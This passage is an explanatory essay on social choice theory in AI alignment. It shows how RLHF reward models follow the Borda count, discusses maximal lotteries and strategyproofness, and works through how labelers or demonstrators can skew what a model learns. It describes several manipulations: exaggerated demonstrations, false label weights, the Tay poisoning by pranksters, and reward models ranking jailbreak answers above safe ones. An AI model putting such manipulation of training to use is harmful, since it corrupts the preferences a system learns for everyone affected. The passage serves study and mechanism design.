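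Repeated actions can give the robot something closer to a rating than a ranking, provided that its assumption about people's mistakes is right. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always, with the probability of choosing option a proportional to e^(βR(a)), where R(a) is the person's reward from a and β measures how consistently she chooses well. Under this assumption, if Alice picks A three times as often as B, her reward from A is higher by (ln 3)/β.

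In one of their experiments, Fickinger and colleagues put everyone's recorded behaviour into one dataset and infer a single reward function from it, instead of a separate one for each person. The inference itself combines people's preferences, so the program contains no formula for combining them. Chatbot developers usually do the same with people's comparisons of responses.

### Learning from comparisons

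In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show a person, called a labeler, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores each response, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes RLHF and its variants as the dominant way to teach models to follow instructions and behave safely. The biggest gains in reasoning came from tasks such as coding, where a program can check the answer, so nobody needs to vote on it.

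Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns scores into predictions. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), a labeler prefers a with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

The reward model gives each response only one score, so it can treat disagreement only as noise. Suppose 60% of labels favour one response over another. Each labeler may choose that response 60% of the time, or 60% of labelers may always choose it and the rest never. The pooled labels look the same in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive,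 such as the labeler's identity.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in one equation that, under idealised conditions, a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count.

Write p(a, b) for the share of labels that prefer a to b. Training minimises a penalty, which for each pair is

−p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) · log σ(r(b) − r(a)).

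If we raise r(a) slightly, this penalty changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), which is the predicted share of wins for a minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all the rivals b, so

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count in another form. Under the Borda count, a voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, so p(a, b) is the average number of points that a earns against b. Training therefore makes each response's total predicted wins equal its average Borda score.

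We still have to show that a higher Borda score means a higher r. If we add ½ to both sides, counting each response as tied with itself, the left-hand side becomes F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses b, including a. F is the same function for every response, and it always rises with t. So r(a) is higher than r(c) exactly when a has a higher Borda score than c.

The proof assumes that:

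- every pair of responses is equally likely to come up for comparison;
- there is an unlimited number of labels;
- the reward model can give any response any score;
- training adds a small penalty for extreme scores. Without it, a response that wins every comparison would have no finite best score. The penalty doesn't change the order.

The mathematics is much older than language models. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

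### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people compare colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The Borda count, with two points for each first place and one for each second, gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A reward model therefore gives red the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best.

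Solving the equation for this example with green's score set to 0 gives about 1.55 for red and about 1.24 for blue. The table compares the model's predictions with the labels.

| Comparison | Share of labels | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| red over green | 100% | 82% |
| blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model's prediction is wrong for every comparison, including the one between red and blue, where it predicts a win for red but blue wins. But the totals are right, with red's wins adding up to 140% in both columns and blue's to 120%. No set of three scores can match all three comparisons, because red does better than blue against green but loses to blue directly.

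Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons. After RLHF, the model named red almost every time. When they removed green from the options, it named blue almost every time, although the simulated preferences between red and blue had not changed. This is the same failure of independence that links Arrow's theorem to strategic voting, as described in the second section.

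They count red's win as a fault because blue has a majority. A supporter of Borda could reply that nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. Borda and Condorcet had the same dispute over the 21 voters, and this example doesn't settle it. It is harder to defend the fact that red's win depends on green being an option, because in RLHF the options depend on which responses the developers happen to sample.

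Adding a near-copy of a response can also change the winner. Suppose we add navy and everyone ranks it just below blue. With four options, blue gets 11 points, red 9, navy 6 and green 4, so blue now wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how often each answer appears in the sample.

The rule also changes if developers first clean the labels, a step that looks like removing noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before they train the reward model. Training then follows Copeland's rule instead of the Borda count. Blue wins two head-to-head votes, red one and green none, so the winner changes from red to blue.

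### What the scores leave out

The Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80% of users and raises it by 20 for each of the rest. Average utility rises by 3.2, but 80% of the labels favor leaving the information out, so training gives including it a lower score.

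Scores rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. That condition fails here because the deviations are much larger for one kind of response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons alone, no matter how many labels are collected.

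A vote can also take place without any disagreement between people. In the public dataset HH-RLHF, labelers chose the more helpful response in one set of comparisons and the more harmless response in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these sets and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The two labeling instructions acted like two groups of voters, and the combined model was a compromise between them.

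Zhao and colleagues go further and treat the questions as the voters. Suppose a model can't tell three questions apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. In a version of their example, a single labeler values the strategies as follows:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

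C is best overall, but it comes second on every question. The Borda count gives A 4 points, C 3 and B 2, so RLHF favours A. Zhao and colleagues argue that RLHF penalises careful reasoning in the same way. Checking one's steps, for example, prevents serious mistakes but doesn't help quite often enough to win most comparisons.

### The same scores as a random draw

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained with RLHF on pooled labels gives each person the same expected utility as a procedure that draws a labeler at random for every query and follows that labeler's choice. This seems to contradict the Borda result.

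A query in their paper is a choice between two responses. The trained model picks a over b with the Bradley–Terry probability, so it sometimes picks the response with the lower score. For example, it chooses red over blue 58% of the time, although red has the higher score.

We can check this result with the colours example. If the three possible queries are equally common, the model picks red in (58 + 82)/3 = 47% of queries, and a randomly drawn labeler picks red in (40 + 100)/3 = 47%. Both pick blue 40% of the time and green 13% of the time, so each person gets the same average utility under the two procedures. As exact fractions, the shares are 7/15, 6/15 and 2/15, which are the Borda scores divided by their total.

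Both results come from the same equation. Training makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, which are what a random labeler would produce. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a more general version, in which each response has a list of features and each person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Training then makes the two procedures deliver the same average amount of each feature.

The difference lies in how the model uses its scores. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the standard method, in which developers reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of response a after training is proportional to

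(its probability before training) × e^(k·r(a)),

where k measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If a query offers two responses that were equally likely before training, the model now picks a over b with probability σ(k(r(a) − r(b))). With k = 1, this is the probability that Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. As k grows, the model picks the higher score more and more reliably, until only the Borda ranking matters. It then picks red in two of the three queries, blue in one and green in none.

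The same thing happens if the model can output any of the three colours, each equally likely at the start. With k = 1 it outputs red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With k = 10 it outputs red 95% of the time, even though red's lead in the scores is small.

This also affects whether labelers can gain by answering dishonestly. In the idealised case where labelers always choose the response they prefer, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the version with k = 1 is strategyproof, as random dictatorship is. If the model instead always names the Borda winner, a labeler can gain by ranking a rival to their preferred response lower than they honestly would.

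The random-labeler result holds on average, not for each query, and only if people use the model for the same mix of queries as in training. If users only ask it to choose between red and blue, the model picks red 58% of the time, while a random labeler picks red 40% of the time. If people care about something that the features don't capture, their utilities under the two procedures can also differ.

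A deployed chatbot fits neither theorem exactly. It writes its own responses instead of choosing between two, and its reward model has to estimate scores for responses that no labeler saw. Still, the random-labeler result makes each person's influence easy to see. A labeler who supplies a third of the labels on every query has the same influence as someone with a one-in-three chance of deciding the outcome.

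Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how RLHF would affect 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Some of them would have been better off if the model had chosen between responses by tossing a coin. But a model that maximised total utility would also have left some people worse off than a coin toss, so pooling the labels isn't the only cause.

### Maximal lotteries as a replacement

Maura-Rivero and coauthors propose replacing the Borda count with *maximal lotteries*, the rule that picked the Italian restaurant for the ten colleagues in the third section. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984.

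We can define the rule with a game. Two players each name an option. The first player wins as many points as there are voters who prefer her option to her opponent's, minus the number who prefer her opponent's. A maximal lottery is a way to randomise between options that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. If M(x, y) is the margin by which x beats y, a lottery p is maximal when

sum over x and y of p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y) ≥ 0

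for every lottery q. For the five people, the best way to play is to name blue, the Condorcet winner, every time. If three people's rankings form a symmetrical cycle, each option wins a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

The rule needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model without a reward model, aiming for responses that people would prefer at least half the time over any other model's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training is a maximal lottery, if people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

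They trained another copy of Gemma with a method of this kind. It named blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green for no good reason. These tests used one prompt and three one-word answers, so they confirm the theory but don't show how well the method works for open-ended conversation.

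Maximal lotteries still don't account for how much people care. The college assistant would leave out the Pell Grants under this rule too, because a majority prefers not to see them.

As the third section explained, they can't be strategyproof either. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give this example:

| Voters | Ranking |
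|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A wins with probability 60%, and B and C with 20% each. Suppose a voter whose true ranking is B, C, A reports C, A, B. A then beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by only 3 to 2, so C wins with probability 60%, and A and B with 20% each. Her false report moves 40 percentage points from her last choice, A, to her second choice, C, and leaves her favourite, B, at 20%. She gains however strongly she feels about each option, even though she ranked her favourite last.

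This lie depends on a cycle. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) considers electorates whose reports always produce a Condorcet winner. Choosing that winner is strategyproof if the number of voters is odd. Brandt and colleagues also show that if maximal lotteries are used in any electorate and honest reports make one option certain to win, no voter can lie to get a lottery that is more likely to give her something better than something worse. But a voter who cares a great deal about her favourite might still lie for a chance of getting it.

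No other rule can avoid the conflict entirely. Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least four options and an odd number of voters (at least five), every lottery that always picks a Condorcet winner can reward a voter for lying. According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), a strategyproof lottery over m options can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of at most 2/m. A majority vote between two randomly chosen options achieves this bound, which is only 20% with ten options.

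*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) relaxes the requirement and counts a lie as successful only if it helps the voter under every set of utilities that fits her ranking. Maximal lotteries fail even this test, as the example shows. A simpler rule passes it. This rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws from all the options with equal probability. That may suit five people with three options, but a language model's options include every possible string of words, so an equal draw would almost always produce nonsense.

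## How can people game an AI that learns from them?

It is less obvious what counts as a false report when a person teaches a robot by example instead of filling in a ballot. Fickinger and colleagues compare what she does with what she would have done if she didn't have to take anyone else's behaviour into account. If she acts differently to change what the robot learns, she is misrepresenting her preferences, even though she hasn't said anything untrue.

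### Misleading demonstrations

In this model, each person gives the robot one *trajectory*, the full sequence of situations she was in and actions she took. The number of possible trajectories is huge (four possible moves at each of 40 steps give about 10²⁴) but finite, so Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies to trajectories as well as ballots. (Its technical condition is that each trajectory must be a dominant strategy for a whole range of utilities, not just in isolated cases.) If everyone always has a dominant strategy, the learning method must be a mixture of unilateral rules, which each use only one person's demonstration, and duples, which can each lead to only two fixed trajectories. Under any other method, somebody's best demonstration will sometimes depend on what the others do.

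The theorem doesn't show what a profitable lie looks like. Fickinger and colleagues find one for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that describes each trajectory by its *features*, such as the time spent in each room. It assumes that a person follows trajectory τ with probability proportional to

e^(w · φ(τ)).

Here φ(τ) lists the trajectory's feature totals and w gives each feature a weight, which is its inferred reward. The dot means that we multiply each total by its weight and add up the results. The weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable satisfy

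feature totals that the weights predict = average feature totals in the demonstrations.

So anyone who can move the average can also move the inferred reward.

Suppose two flatmates share a cleaning robot, and the only feature is how many minutes of each hour it spends in the kitchen instead of the hall. One flatmate wants 40 minutes and the other wants 20. If both demonstrate what they want, the average is 30, and the robot infers that the two rooms are equally rewarding. If the first flatmate instead cleans the kitchen for the whole hour, the average rises to 40, and she gets the 40 minutes she wanted. To match that average, the robot favours the kitchen by two to one, so the inferred reward for a minute there rises from 0 to about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

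With N people, the demonstration that gives her what she wants is

N × (what she wants the robot to do) − (the sum of everyone else's demonstrations).

The same trick worked on the thermostat in the third section when it took the mean of the reported temperatures. The second flatmate can respond by staying out of the kitchen, which brings the average back to 30 minutes. Larger groups are harder to move. If nine other flatmates each demonstrate 20 minutes, she would need to spend 220 minutes in the kitchen to get the average she wants. She has only an hour, so she can raise the average from 22 minutes to 24 at most.

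Real tasks have many features, and a person can't be in two places at once, so she can't simply choose her feature totals. Fickinger and colleagues turn the search into a least-squares problem. The unknowns are how often she takes each action in each situation at each step. On a grid of 30 squares with four moves and 40 steps, there are 4,800 unknowns, far fewer than the 10²⁴ possible sequences of moves. The feature totals are weighted sums of these unknowns, and the rules of movement are linear equations. A computer can therefore find the closest match to her target in polynomial time, which grows only as a power of the problem's size. This method lacks even the weak protection against strategic voters that NP-hardness gives some voting rules.

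She needs to know what the others demonstrated to do this calculation. It minimises the distance between the robot's feature totals and the ones she wants, which is only a proxy for her utility. If she can't reach her target, the closest match may not be the best result for her, because the distance weights all features equally and she may care about some more than others. In the earlier of their two papers, Fickinger and colleagues call the solver heuristic and its answers approximate.

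They tested the solver on a simulated grid of 5 by 6 squares with three features and 40 steps. The robot pooled one trajectory from each of two people, and only the second person was strategic. She valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, which she also valued, honesty was her best choice. When he cared only about the third feature, which she didn't value, the solver returned a misleading trajectory for her. In the later paper, Fickinger and colleagues report that the solver took very little time to run, and that social welfare rose significantly once the second person had enough reason to be honest. The experiment involved only two people on one grid, so it doesn't show how often such a conflict would arise in practice.

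### How well does Tay fit?

Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from tweets. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its tweets. Fickinger and colleagues identify three problems. First, Tay learned from people who knew they could manipulate it, rather than from conversations they would have had anyway. Second, Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment. Third, the users disagreed with one another, and the pranksters got their way by sending extreme messages, and a great many of them.

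The extreme messages sent to Tay fit the model best. If Tay moved towards an average of what it read, a few very racist tweets could shift it further than many mild ones, just as a full hour in the kitchen shifts the cleaning robot further than 40 minutes.

But a strategic demonstrator in the model shows the robot something other than what she wants it to do. If the pranksters wanted Tay to post racist comments, their racist tweets were an honest demonstration, and a learning method that rewarded honesty would not have stopped them. They were exaggerating only if their tweets were more extreme than the ones they hoped to get back. Each person in the model also provides only one trajectory, whereas sending thousands of tweets is more like stuffing a ballot box. The model counts only the demonstrators' preferences, not Microsoft's. Fickinger and colleagues don't examine how Tay processed tweets,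 so it's unclear from their account whether it inferred anything like a reward.

### Lying with labels

An RLHF labeler repeatedly chooses between two responses, and a method that looks for a pattern in her choices can find a false one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each labeler's preferences by a list of weights, one for each feature of a response. Her utility from a response is the weighted sum of its features. An honest labeler chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by her true weights. A strategic labeler invents other weights and answers every comparison as if they were her own. The paper doesn't count changing individual labels afterwards as misreporting, because a labeler might do that just to correct a random slip.

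Their example has two labelers and two features, which we can think of as technical detail and plain language. Labeler 1 cares only about detail and has weights (1, 0). Labeler 2 cares only about plain language and has weights (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). The developers use a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each labeler's weights separately and chooses the response with the highest total utility. (The method is cautious when it has little data, but the example assumes unlimited labels.)

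If both labelers are honest, the method chooses a, whose total is 1, over b, whose total is 3/4. Labeler 1 gets 1/2. Suppose she instead pretends to dislike plain language and labels as if her weights were (1, −1).

| | Labeler 1's true utility | Labeler 1's reported utility | Labeler 2's utility | True total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Response b | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

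Labeler 1's invented dislike of plain language cancels out labeler 2's preference for it, so the method now chooses b. Her utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. If labeler 2 also misreports, giving (−1, 1), the two sets of weights add up to (0, 0), and the method scores every response equally.

Labeler 1 prefers b to a whether or not she lies, so lying only raises how often she picks b over a from 56% to 68%. On other comparisons, lying requires her to favour the response she likes less. For example, she truly prefers a to a response with features (2/5, 0), but her false weights favour that response over a.

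The same lie can also work against an egalitarian method such as MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximise the utility of the worst-off labeler. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), so she gets 1/2 from response a and 3/8 from response b. With honest labels, the method chooses a, which gives both labelers 1/2. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from a, so the method chooses b. Her true utility rises to 3/4, while labeler 2 becomes the worst-off, with 3/8.

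### How much harm can one labeler do?

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all of the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. In a version of their proof, ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. An eleventh cares only about humour, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. There are two possible responses:

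| | Accuracy | Humour | Bullet points | True total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 9.9990 | 9.9990 |
| Response b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 9.9995 |

The eleventh labeler gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. She labels as if she gave bullet points a weight of 10 and didn't care about anything else. Response b then wins by a tiny margin, so she gains 0.01 while the true total falls from almost 10 to 0.01.

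This works because she can report a weight as large as the other ten labelers' weights combined. If each of them also had a weight of 10, *a* would lead by about 100 to 10 and her lie would fail. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as the average utility, but this proof uses the sum. The average drops from about 0.91 to 0.001, the same proportion as the sum.

A labeler can get a weight of 10 without typing it in, because the method estimates how strongly she prefers something from how consistently she chooses it. When two responses differ by one unit of a feature, someone with a weight of 1 picks the one she prefers 73% of the time, while someone with a weight of 10 almost always does. A labeler who mechanically follows one rule, even with no intent to mislead, therefore seems to care far more than one who hesitates.

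### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof?

Both of these methods estimate each labeler's preferences separately. Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels, which on average serves people as well as following a randomly drawn labeler on each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this result to show that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by lying. A labeler controls only her own labels, and each time she chooses a response, it becomes more likely to win that query. She therefore does best to choose the response she prefers every time, so RLHF is strategyproof if honest labelers always do this.

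The result changes if honest labels are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Suppose there is only one kind of query, a labeler supplies a fifth of the labels, and her preferred response is worth 1 more to her than the other. If she labels honestly, she picks it 73% of the time. If she acts as if the difference were 3, she picks it 95% of the time, and the model chooses it about 4 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting exaggerating always helps the labeler, and that no report is best because a stronger exaggeration is always slightly better. A labeler who honestly picks her preferred response 95% of the time has less to gain, because she can raise that rate by only 5 percentage points.

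With or without noise, then, a labeler's best policy under pooled RLHF is to choose the response she prefers as consistently as she can. Whether that is manipulation depends on where the noise comes from. If she sometimes picks the worse response because she is careless, the "exaggeration" is just paying attention, and developers should welcome it. If she wavers because she cares little which response wins, the exaggeration hides how weak her preference is.

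Wojtowicz and colleagues use this noise to reconcile their result with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. A noisy labeler can misstate how strongly she prefers a response, while a deterministic labeler can misstate only which response she prefers. But this can't be the whole explanation. If Pessimistic Social Welfare ignored strength and scaled every labeler's list of weights to the same length, Labeler 1 could still make b win, by 0.53 to 0.50, by falsely reporting a dislike of plain language. The lie works because the method adds up weights inferred from all the comparisons, so a false answer on one comparison can change the result of another. In the random-labeler procedure, the labels on one query don't affect the result of any other.

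Whether labelers have an incentive to misreport also depends on how the model uses its scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each labeler always picks the response she prefers, and they pool the labels, yet they find an incentive to misreport. This is because their model always outputs the Borda winner, while the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues study chooses each response with its Bradley–Terry probability.

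The five people and three colours from the previous section show the difference. Suppose one of the three blue supporters, who rank blue first, red second and green third, falsely labels green as better than red. The table shows how often the model picks each colour if the three possible queries are equally common. As before, k measures how hard the developers push towards high scores, and k = 1 is the case that Wojtowicz and colleagues study.

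| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, everyone honest | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| k = 1, one blue supporter lies | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| k = 10, everyone honest | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| k = 10, one blue supporter lies | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With k = 1, the lie hurts the person who tells it. Her first choice, blue, does no better, and her last choice, green, gains at the expense of her second. With k = 10, the same lie moves 15 percentage points from red to blue.

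So the proof that RLHF is strategyproof requires pooled labels, labelers who always choose what they prefer, and a model that doesn't optimise its scores more strongly than the labels justify. It also requires the conditions behind the random-labeler result, such as the same mix of queries in training and in use. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat maximising the score as the normal aim of RLHF. A deployed chatbot probably falls between the two cases, because training usually penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

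Real labelers aren't deterministic either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many people label without a settled opinion, in which case they may have no true preference to misreport.

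### Do labelers do this in practice?

The papers by Fickinger, Kleine Buening, Wojtowicz and their colleagues show what a strategic person could gain. None of them reports field evidence of paid labelers or chatbot users giving false feedback to steer a model, and Tay is the only real incident among their examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues worry that labelers might misreport to promote their own views, but present this only as a possibility. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine learning and social choice, lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems.

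Studies of labelers show that their answers depend on more than the two responses in front of them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that showing labelers one short video about an agent's behaviour significantly shifted the preferences they gave. People who consider what an agent can do are closer to thinking strategically about it, but nothing in this result suggests that they were trying to mislead anyone.

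Strategic labels, like strategic ballots, would also be hard to recognise, because developers can't easily tell a lie from an unusual taste or a lapse of attention. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate experiment on reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the training labels to halve the reward signal, but the standard accuracy measure barely changed, so a developer who relied on it could miss the damage. Wu didn't test lies told with a particular goal, and someone who chose which labels to falsify might need fewer.

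Each person in a large labeling project has little influence, which is one reason to expect little strategic labeling. Suppose the 2,387 people whose comparisons Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed all had equal weight in a pooled model. If one of them started picking her preferred response every time instead of 73% of the time, the model would choose it only about 0.01 percentage points more often. A paid labeler may never use the model, in which case she wouldn't benefit even from that small change. The incentive is stronger for someone who supplies many of the labels on a narrow topic, for a group that coordinates, or for one person with many accounts. It is also stronger in a small group. In a family of four that trains its own assistant, the same change by one member would shift the model's choices by almost 7 percentage points.

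## Can the learning be designed so that honesty pays?

Developers who expect strategic labelers can design the task so that false demonstrations leave the labeler worse off, change how they combine people's answers, or charge people for their influence. Researchers have proved guarantees for each approach, but every guarantee depends on conditions that a real AI system may not meet.

### Demonstrations with consequences

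In the previous section, a flatmate wanted a cleaning robot to spend 40 minutes of each hour in the kitchen, and she got this by cleaning the kitchen for a whole hour herself. The lie had no downside for her because only the robot's later behaviour counted. In a real flat, she would also have to live with the hall she left dirty during that hour.

Fickinger and colleagues build this cost into the game. They call a game *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own work. Each person now picks the demonstration τ that maximises

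β · R(τ) + R(what the robot does after it has seen all the demonstrations),

where R is her reward and β is the weight she puts on her own work relative to the robot's.

Suppose each step of a task earns a whole number of points from 0 to M. Fickinger and colleagues state, without printing a proof, that if β is greater than M, everyone has a dominant strategy under any learning method. In a one-step task, anyone who doesn't demonstrate her best action loses at least one point, which lowers her payoff by at least β. The robot's action is worth between 0 and M to her, so she can gain at most M by lying.

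Longer tasks need a larger β. One wasted step may still lose her only one point, but it could change what the robot does at all T steps, so she could gain up to MT. Suppose M = 1, T = 40 and β = 2, and one wasted step makes the robot do what she likes at all 40 steps instead of none. She gets 2 × 40 + 0 = 80 if she is honest and 2 × 39 + 40 = 118 if she wastes the step. To rule out every lie of this kind, β has to exceed MT, which is 40 here. Averaging the rewards over the steps doesn't help, because the smallest loss is then 1/T and the largest gain is M, so the ratio of gain to loss is still MT.

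Ties are another problem. If two demonstrations earn her the same amount, she loses nothing by choosing the one that steers the robot better, and which one that is may depend on the other people. She then has no dominant strategy, however large β is, but she will still show the robot something that is truly best for her.

When rewards aren't whole numbers, the stated bound becomes M/γ, where γ is the gap between a person's highest reward and her next highest. If she values the kitchen at 1 and the hall at 0.99, β has to exceed 100 even in a one-step task. In a longer task, the relevant gap is between her best complete demonstration and her second best, which can be smaller still.

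Consequences reduce lying well before β reaches these bounds. Suppose three people vote by plurality on three options, with ties broken at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. One voter values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for B and one for C. If she votes for A, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth about 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for B, B wins and she gets 0.4, so she lies. Now suppose that she also personally receives whatever she votes for, with β = 1. Voting for A is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and voting for B is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly.

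Without consequences, a voter in this game can gain by lying if her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true of one third of all possible lists of utilities. With β = 1, she can gain only if twice the value of her second choice exceeds the value of her first choice plus 1/3, which is true of one ninth of the lists. Fickinger and colleagues report both shares. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3(2β + 1)) for any β, which falls to 1/63 at β = 10 but never reaches zero.

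The cleaning robot shows a similar pattern. Suppose the first flatmate's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from 40 minutes, both for her own cleaning and for the robot's. With β = 1, her best demonstration falls from 60 minutes in the kitchen to 44. The robot then spends 32 minutes there. It would have spent 30 if she had been honest, and 40 if she had cared only about the robot's cleaning and not her own.

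In the grid simulation, the strategic demonstrator became honest once β passed 100. This result doesn't test the bound, because the solver trades off her own reward against the robot's final distance from her target, instead of against the reward she gets from the robot.

The full guarantee isn't very useful in practice, because it holds only when people have little reason to care what the AI does later. If β is 40 and the flatmate and the robot each do a perfect job, the robot provides only 1/41 of her total reward. A household robot that watches her for a day and then works for a year has a β of about 1/365. The smaller reductions in lying are more useful, since they need only some real consequences.

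Those consequences also have to come from the preferences the AI is meant to learn. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous tweets, because people face consequences for profanity at work. Those consequences would have discouraged racist pranks, but also some honest opinions, because people at work avoid saying things their employer dislikes even when they believe them.

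A demonstration also shows only what a person likes best, so it can miss a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues propose a second design, in which the robot controls the rewards while it learns. The robot asks each person in turn to choose an action, and carries it out only if she hasn't chosen it before. People would rather have a good thing sooner than later, so each picks her favourite first, then her second favourite, and so on.

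After each round, the robot may stop and take an action at random. If it never stops, it draws an action with probability proportional to its harmonic score. The total probability of stopping early is one half, so this is the harmonic rule from the third section, applied to rankings that people reveal by taking rewards in order. With m actions, the stated distortion is of order √(m log m). The model doesn't cover situations that change over time, and each person has to try every action once.

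### What any honest method must give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a way to combine labels that removes the reward for lying even when labeling has no consequences of its own. They first prove that with N labelers, no such "strategyproof" method can guarantee more than 1/N of the best possible welfare.

For deterministic methods, the proof treats labeling as an election. Each labeler values her favourite response at 1, her second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method either is a dictatorship or can select at most two different responses. Under a dictatorship, the other labelers may all rank the dictator's favourite last and share a favourite that the dictator ranks second. The method then gives a total welfare of about 1, while the shared favourite would have given almost N, where N is the number of labelers.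 If the method can select only two responses, all the labelers may value both at almost 0, so total welfare can be close to zero.

For lotteries, the proof uses an example like the Italian restaurant in the third section, where everybody has a different favourite and the same second choice. The proof considers only mixtures of dictatorships and duples, but Gibbard's theorem also allows a rule that draws a labeler and then picks her first or second choice with equal probability. This rule would pick the shared second choice half the time. To show that it also does badly, we need an example in which each labeler has many private options that she values at almost 1 and ranks above the shared one.

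### The pessimistic median

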